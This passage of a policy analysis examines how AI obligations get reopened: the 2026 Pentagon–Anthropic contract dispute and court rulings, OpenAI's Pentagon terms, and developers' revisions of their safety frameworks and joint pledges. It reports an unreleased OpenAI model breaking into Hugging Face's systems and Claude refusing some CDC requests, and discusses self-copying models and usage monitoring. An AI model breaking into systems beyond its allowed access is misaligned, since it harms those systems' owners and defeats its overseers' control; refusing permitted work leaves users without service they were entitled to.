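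Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

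By then the Pentagon was renegotiating as well as discussing a new platform, because Anthropic would also lose the work it already had if it refused. In Salacuse's terms, this was an extra-deal demand backed by a threat.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, the same week that Anthropic revised its safety framework. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

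The economics of hold-up helps to explain why he went so far. Threatening to cancel an award of at most $200 million gave the Pentagon little leverage, because losing it would not have hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic estimated that the wider measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. The government set out to worsen Anthropic's outside option, rather than wait for it to worsen, by threatening the company's business with everyone else.

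The talks continued. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found the memo and the message hard to reconcile. Both make more sense if the designation was a bargaining tool, although Michael may have hoped that a signed contract would remove his concerns.

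The Pentagon does not do well on the four questions for telling justified revision from opportunism. The limits were not new, and the main change was in the Pentagon's own policy. It also combined its demand with threats. In its favour, it could offer Anthropic a place on GenAI.mil, which would have brought the company more users.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument is about who decides military policy. Congress makes the laws that govern the armed forces, an elected president commands them, and courts can check both. If a supplier adds its own limits to lawful military action, company executives whom voters cannot remove are making military policy. The Pentagon also buys AI from several companies. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task, and any company could lengthen its list at the next renewal.

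Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to depend on such a call during an attack.

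The Pentagon could cite two other incidents. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company did not object to that use. Neither incident is good evidence of bad faith, but both help explain why a military buyer would worry about a model that might refuse an order.

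This worry is harder to dismiss than the complaint about the contract, because a developer uses training to shape what a model will do, and the buyer can't easily see how. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

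All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic never denied the Pentagon's right to do so. It is a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes parts for military aircraft from using Claude in its payroll department. The talk of a "veto" was also exaggerated, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its two limits existed only in the contract. But a department that keeps its contracts would still be bound by them, so this does not fully answer Hegseth's objection.

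### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published the main clauses, then amended them within days.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad use, with two prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human |
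| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, compliance with existing law; after the amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Military intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | No use by agencies such as the NSA without a further change to the contract |
| Means of checking use | Almost none | Cloud deployment, with safety systems that OpenAI runs |

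The first row is the most important for understanding the others. Anthropic's limits went beyond the law, so the Pentagon could have broken the contract without doing anything illegal. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's general principle and then listed rules that the Pentagon had to follow anyway. A promise to obey existing law gives the supplier grounds to complain under the contract if the government breaks that law, but it does not forbid anything that was previously allowed.

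The weapons clause is weak because it applies only where some other rule requires human control, and some of those rules come from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The main policy, a directive on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is not the same as requiring a human to approve each attack.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The wording supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. The contract cites the weapons directive by its date, January 2023. It cites the surveillance statutes by the years Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended them many times since. A government lawyer could argue that those citations include future amendments.

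The original surveillance clause did not cover Amodei's example of purchased records, since buying them is legal. The amendment addressed this by barring the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans and specifically mentioning personal data acquired commercially. This was a real improvement, which OpenAI obtained after signing, when the public reaction had given it more leverage.

Critics then turned to two words in the amended text. The system may not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst used the model to search a huge collection of foreign messages, thousands of Americans might appear in it because they wrote to people abroad. The Pentagon could say that the clause permits the search because the analyst did not set out to monitor those Americans, even if the result is a detailed record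 of what they wrote. Anthropic's term had no such test of intent, but "mass surveillance" is also vague, and the two sides could have argued for months over how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass".

The exclusion of military intelligence agencies is easier to apply, because either the NSA is using the system under this contract or it isn't. The parties can remove the exclusion by modifying the contract, but the Pentagon would have to ask openly, and OpenAI could refuse.

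OpenAI relies most on the way it delivers its models. They run in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, OpenAI controls the safety software around them, and its staff with security clearances take part. This gives OpenAI a chance to notice forbidden uses, a chance Anthropic never had. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them. OpenAI's software may detect a request to analyse someone's movements, but it will often be unable to determine whether that person is American, or whether an officer reviewed a target before an attack.

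Amodei, the harshest critic, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He soon apologised for the tone. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the memo did not reflect his considered views and was already out of date. OpenAI maintained that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

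Both companies have a point. Anthropic's prohibitions were clearer than OpenAI's, but it had almost no way of checking that they were followed, which OpenAI was better able to do. OpenAI's right to terminate is less reassuring than it would be with a private customer, because the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor in the country just for declining to change its terms.

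### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes. The cases produced opposite results.

In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed in April, but the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the other court had ruled.

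On 27 August she gave final judgment, mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also held the designation unlawful under Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She read this to mean covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. They also stopped arguing that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation.

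Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action. More importantly for contract drafters, Judge Lin did not restore the disputed terms or decide whether the Pentagon was entitled to insist on "all lawful uses". Anthropic had not sued for breach of contract, and she left the government free to end its contracts by lawful means. The judgment removed the punishment for Anthropic's refusal, but it gave the company no right to keep the Pentagon as a customer on the old terms.

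The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. In April the judges refused to suspend the ban while they considered the case. They contrasted the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

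On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Its motives may be noble, but the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted from his opinion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes.

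The judges disagreed partly because the statutes differ and partly because they drew different conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted. Katsas found that the contract dispute was the cause, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin took the continued negotiation as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage. The timing and terms of Hegseth's threat favour Katsas's explanation, since he made it on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the clause. But the threat came after weeks of press coverage of the dispute, and it favours Lin that both Hegseth's announcement and Michael's memo dwelt on Anthropic's rhetoric and its conduct in the press. The Pentagon may well have wanted both to get the clause and to make an example of a critic.

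Under the ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government, and contractors may use Claude for unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

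If the September ruling stands, it could also give the government legal grounds to exclude OpenAI. The National Law Review warns that the government could treat a software company as a risk merely because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. OpenAI needs this kind of continuing control to check how the Pentagon uses its models and to make its limits credible.

### Lessons for drafting

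Sellers should put their most important limits in the contract that the final user signs. Anthropic's limits were in a usage policy that its partners had accepted, and a year later people were still arguing about whether those limits had been part of the deal. The contract should also provide that the buyer cannot change the terms through a later policy memo. With that clause, Hegseth's January order would have been only an instruction to ask for an amendment.

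The parties should settle whether the limits still apply when the product is deployed on new platforms. The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil. If the July award had extended the limits to every later deployment, the Pentagon would have had to admit from the start that it was renegotiating. If the award had confined the limits to existing platforms, Anthropic could have declined the new work without putting the old work at risk, at least under the contract.

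Exceptions need a procedure that works in an emergency. The real-time phone call was among the Pentagon's most persuasive complaints, and the parties could have addressed it in advance with an escape clause, such as one allowing a senior officer to suspend a limit for 48 hours during an attack and report to the supplier afterwards. Anthropic might have rejected this for autonomous weapons, because it objected that Claude is unreliable, and an emergency does not make a model more reliable. The clause would have been easier to accept for surveillance.

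A buyer that also makes the rules should not be able to loosen a contract by changing them. Where a limit refers to a law or policy, the drafter can attach the text in force on the day of signing. It also helps to check that the clause forbids something the law does not, because otherwise the seller has in effect agreed to "all lawful uses". General techniques for clear wording also help, such as describing a forbidden act without referring to anyone's intentions.

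AI contracts raise a problem that most supply contracts do not, because the product itself can refuse the buyer's requests. Anthropic's usage policy was a promise by the user, but Claude's refusals are trained into the model, and the D.C. Circuit relied on those refusals. A contract should list the kinds of request the model will refuse, and the buyer should test for them before accepting the model. The Pentagon already tested each Claude model before approving it. A signed list would have made it harder to argue later that the supplier might be hiding restrictions, although under the September ruling even a disclosed restriction may count as manipulation.

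No contract term can stop a government from using its statutory powers, but a supplier can keep a good record and a good alternative to the deal. Anthropic's negotiators stayed polite in their emails and repeatedly offered to help with a transition, and Judge Lin relied on both facts. Going public gave Anthropic a successful free speech claim in California, but Michael's memo cited the publicity as evidence that the company was hostile. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A start-up that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue would probably have signed before the deadline.

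Buyers can avoid much of this by stating their terms early. If the Pentagon had made "all lawful uses" a condition of bidding for the July 2025 award, Anthropic could have chosen not to bid, and the military would not have built its work around a model whose terms it would not accept.

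## How AI developers change their own safety commitments

On 24 February 2026, the same week it refused to change its terms for the Pentagon, Anthropic replaced a safety commitment it had made to the public with a set of public goals. Since 2023 the company had said that, without adequate safeguards, it would not train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe. It could replace the commitment without anyone else's agreement because nobody else was a party to it.

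The promise was part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capability levels trigger which safeguards. Frameworks are the easiest AI obligations to reopen, because the same developer writes, interprets and amends them, and judges its own compliance.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to choose the board. The officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. About once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an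 internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

The formula for late conditions becomes very simple here. When a developer changes its own promise, nobody can refuse, so the chance of acceptance is 1 and the loss from a failed deal drops out. What remains is

d > R

so a developer gains by weakening a promise whenever the extra freedom is worth more to it than the damage to its reputation. Competition raises d, because a pause costs more when rivals are close behind. R depends mostly on whether employees, customers and governments remember the old text and care about it, although laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to add legal duties.

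### Anthropic's pause commitment

The original policy used if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third in detail and left the fourth and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. In May 2025 it activated the third level, which includes software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons.

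Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and keep running without human help would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more tests. It also extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six. The company gave reasons for both changes, and neither changed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still began with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

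Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

| Subject | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may proceed if it explains why the benefits justify the risks |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus a less demanding plan for Anthropic |
| Future safety work | Tied to the next safety level | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
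| Careless rivals | A possible reason to lower safeguards, if Anthropic added little risk | The reason Anthropic will not commit alone |
| Reports | Mostly tied to particular models | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |

The change matters most for a model that could do the work of a large team of top AI researchers. Anthropic now recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. But Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep records of all its important development work, and publish the results with an outside review. If it falls short of the recommendation, it must describe the gap, but it may still go ahead. The main check is internal approval by both the board and the trust, which is required if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that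 rivals are just as dangerous.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have their risks under control, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough.

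Anthropic has revised the policy more often since version 3.0. It had published only four versions in the 29 months before that, but by 8 July 2026 it had reached version 3.4. It publishes each version and logs the changes, but anyone relying on a clause now has to check often that the clause is still there.

A developer can slow down without having promised to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that it described the decision as independent of any security incident. The delay is some evidence that the company meant what it said about still caring. But a rival or a government deciding in March whether to slow down could not have counted on the delay.

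### How OpenAI loosened its framework and then tightened it

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's later change because it applies only after a rival has released such a system. Its weak point is that OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, usually with little information about them.

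Events in summer 2026 seriously tested the framework. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold. New monitoring needed extra computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models were using. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*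 confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own rule can restrain it. OpenAI had set a threshold in writing, and when an important product seemed to reach it, the company made real sacrifices. It is unclear how much the framework influenced that decision, because the Hugging Face breach had led to a lawsuit and heavy criticism, which gave OpenAI other reasons to be careful that summer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI maintained the breach was only part of the explanation.

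OpenAI also decided that the framework was no longer enough and said in August that it would revise it. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI had also cut frontier training off from the live internet.

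These changes mostly made the rules stricter, so they don't look like opportunism. The way OpenAI made them is more worrying. It announced them in posts on its website and had apparently not published a new version of the framework by early December. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the 2025 clause on rivals still applies, or which of the new practices OpenAI regards as commitments. OpenAI could later drop one of those practices without amending any policy.

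A developer can also weaken a framework by changing who carries it out. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, a framework that requires difficult tests does little good if the developer has too few people to run them, and comparing the old and new texts would not reveal the problem.

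### What the AI Safety Index counted

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. The evidence came mostly from public documents, along with a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

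| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | What the reviewers found about its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Replaced a unilateral pause with one to consider, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Left room to adjust requirements if competitors behave differently |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | "Effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions |
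| Meta | D+ | C- | Backslid on its pause commitments |
| xAI | F | D | Had thresholds that were "effectively non-binding" |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

The reviewers called the retreat by the first four companies a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. They were particularly critical of promises that lapse when competitors don't follow similar rules. This criticism is sound, because if four developers each promise to pause only if the other three do, they can all keep their promises whether all of them pause or none do. The developers' public calls for a pause in 2026 have the same defect. According to the Index, they depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China,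 stopping together on terms that everyone can verify, and no company has offered to go first.

The evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for Google DeepMind and Meta. Anyone can check the finding about Anthropic against the two versions of its policy, but the findings about the other two companies come from a reviewer's brief remarks. Those two companies also extended their frameworks. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, while Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks.

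The panel that gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework also blamed it for damaging everyone else's. The grade covers four indicators, about how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and a detailed policy can do well on these even if it lets the company proceed. The clause about stopping is therefore a better guide than the grade to whether a developer will stop. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

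Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long favoured strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. This may well have made the grades harsher, though it does not change what the texts contain. The evidence also stops two months before OpenAI slowed work on Astra, so it leaves out a point in favour of OpenAI's framework.

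### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who joined after the company had made its original promises, have defended the change. They argue, in part, that a pause by Anthropic alone might not make anyone safer, because the danger to society comes from all developers together. The company wrote in the policy that if it stopped and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

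This argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. It would be right if rivals raced ahead and governments ignored the pause. But a leading company that gave up revenue because its own model frightened it would send a more convincing warning than any report could. Anthropic used to hope for something similar. It expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

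Developers also argue that their early rules were a mistake. Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

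The safeguards for later models might also be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research organisation, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the spirit of the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

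Criticism of the change comes mainly from people who accept much of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would, but he objected that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold the company accountable.

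Criticising even justified changes helps deter developers from breaking promises. If nobody minds when a developer drops a promise for good reasons, R falls to almost nothing, and the next developer will always be able to find a good reason. But such criticism also discourages developers from admitting that a rule has failed. If a company expects the same criticism for an open amendment as for a quiet breach, it may prefer the breach, which people might not notice. Critics should therefore be noticeably harder on a breach than on an amendment, as Mowshowitz was when he approved of the announcement itself.

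The earlier texts show that Anthropic had always kept the right to amend its policy, so it broke no procedural rule. But this defence would excuse any change. If that were enough, the original promise would have meant only that Anthropic would have safeguards until it announced otherwise.

A clause in version 2, quoted by Mowshowitz, is more informative because it dealt with this problem. Under it, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own models would then add little danger. In return, Anthropic would admit how high the overall risk was and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

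In February, Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy rather than this exception. It wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The amendment gave Anthropic more freedom than the exception would have. The exception applied only if a rival crossed the line first, but the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross it without the safeguards it recommends to others. Mowshowitz is right that this is more than a natural development of a "living document".

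This counts against Anthropic on two of the four questions for judging a revision. Competition was not a new fact, and the people who drafted the policy had foreseen it and written down what should follow. The ambiguity of the tests is a better excuse, because hardly anyone in 2023 could have known how unclear the results would be. But it only justifies changing how Anthropic decides whether a model is dangerous. To justify the freedom to go ahead with a model it has decided is dangerous, the company needs the argument about a lone pause.

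Anthropic does better on the remaining questions. It offered the public something in return, mainly the regular Risk Reports, and it kept its existing safeguards in place while it changed the rules for later models. It also made the change before it reached the higher levels, although Mowshowitz suspects that it was already deciding case by case when it released Opus 4.6. On balance, the decision to revise was defensible, but the original promise was careless. A developer that will restrain itself only if others do should say so from the start, and should make unconditional promises only about what it would do alone.

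### Promises that companies make together

According to InfoCom, OpenAI said it had to decide on its own pauses without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Its leaders have since proposed shared limits on capability. A joint pledge is meant to remove that uncertainty by having everyone accept the same restraint at once.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set of thresholds.

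The companies have kept the first promise fairly well. Of the nine developers in the Index, five had published frameworks by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had none, more than a year after the deadline. One reviewer dismissed signatures without a framework as "generic and used only as a reference".

The promise not to develop dangerous models was always weaker, because each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to go ahead with a model that it considers a significant risk in absolute terms. Anthropic could answer that the test in Seoul was whether a risk is intolerable, and that it has never described such a risk that way. That answer would reinterpret the promise, and the Seoul signatories appointed nobody to rule on whether the reinterpretation is valid.

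The White House accord of September 2026, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is more practical in some ways. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team with the power to make them work, outside auditors and board committees. Outsiders can partly check whether these are in place. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

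But the accord contains no capability threshold and no promise to pause. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company writes the controls, it could replace a demanding one with an easy one and still pass its audit, as long as the easy one works as intended. An auditor would need to compare each year's controls with the previous year's to catch this.

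Although the accord came with no means of enforcement, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. This would add a legal penalty to R. But a regulator needs a definite promise to enforce, and a company could defend almost any controls as "robust", the word used in the accord. Duball also noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

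The follow-up has been quicker than after Seoul. On 3 December 2026 the heads of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. The companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on the White House announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum oversight standards.

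These dates make the accord harder to reopen quietly, because anyone will be able to see in January which companies have named an auditor. The standards are a more difficult case because the companies are writing them after receiving credit for signing. Each company therefore has a reason to argue for a minimum it already meets.

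## Writing obligations that are hard to reinterpret

A party can weaken an obligation without amending it if the text has a second plausible reading. The United States did this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union in 1972 to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to test such defences, and announced that the treaty had always allowed the tests.

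### The ABM Treaty and its two readings

In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space, with lasers and other new technology. Three passages in the treaty determined whether he could test these weapons.

| Passage | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II: an ABM system is one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars | The list gives the examples of 1972, and the definition covers anything that does the same job | The list is complete, so a laser is not an ABM system |
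| Article V: no developing, testing or deploying of sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems | Covers lasers in space | Covers only the 1972 technology |
| Agreed Statement D: if systems using "other physical principles" appear, the parties will discuss limits on them | Deals with fixed systems on land, the only kind the treaty allowed | Is the only rule on new technology, and restrains only its deployment |

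The Reagan administration had told Congress, in its annual arms control reports, that Article V applied to directed-energy weapons such as lasers. In October 1985 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded the broad reading was correct, and the national security adviser announced this reading on television. Allies and members of Congress protested. About a week later the secretary of state, George Shultz, said the broad reading was fully justified but the programme would keep to the narrow one.

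Sofaer had a respectable argument from the text. Lawyers try to avoid readings that make a passage redundant, and Agreed Statement D would seem redundant if Article V already banned testing future systems in space. But the narrow reading also gave the statement a purpose, because without it a country might have replaced its permitted land-based radars and interceptors with lasers. The broad reading had the strange result of banning tests of an old-fashioned interceptor in space while allowing tests of a better weapon there.

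Sofaer also cited the secret negotiating record, in which he said the Soviets had resisted a ban on future technology. Most of the American negotiators who spoke publicly disagreed, including the delegation's leader, Gerard Smith, but Paul Nitze, another member, supported Sofaer. Some Soviet evidence also supported him. In 1972 the Soviet defence minister had said that the treaty put no limits on research and experimental work.

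Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave the Senate's main answer in three speeches in March 1987. He argued that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and that both countries had followed it since. He found the negotiating record less clear, but thought it also supported the narrow reading. Congress then limited the programme's funding to tests that fitted that reading. When the Senate approved another arms treaty in 1988, it did so on the condition that the president would not abandon their shared understanding of the text without the Senate's consent or a new law. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993.

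The Soviet Union objected throughout, but the Senate did more to stop the reinterpretation because it controlled funding and had a record of what officials had told it in 1972. The Technology Prosperity Deal never went before a legislature, so no one outside the two governments has a similar record with which to hold them to an agreed meaning.

### How treaty law reads a text

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets general rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, a reader interprets the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reader also considers the parties' later agreements about the meaning, and later conduct that shows they agreed on it. If the parties meant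 a word in a special sense, that sense applies.

Article 32 lets the reader consult earlier drafts, minutes and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty. The reader can always use this material to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but can use it to determine the meaning only if interpretation under Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

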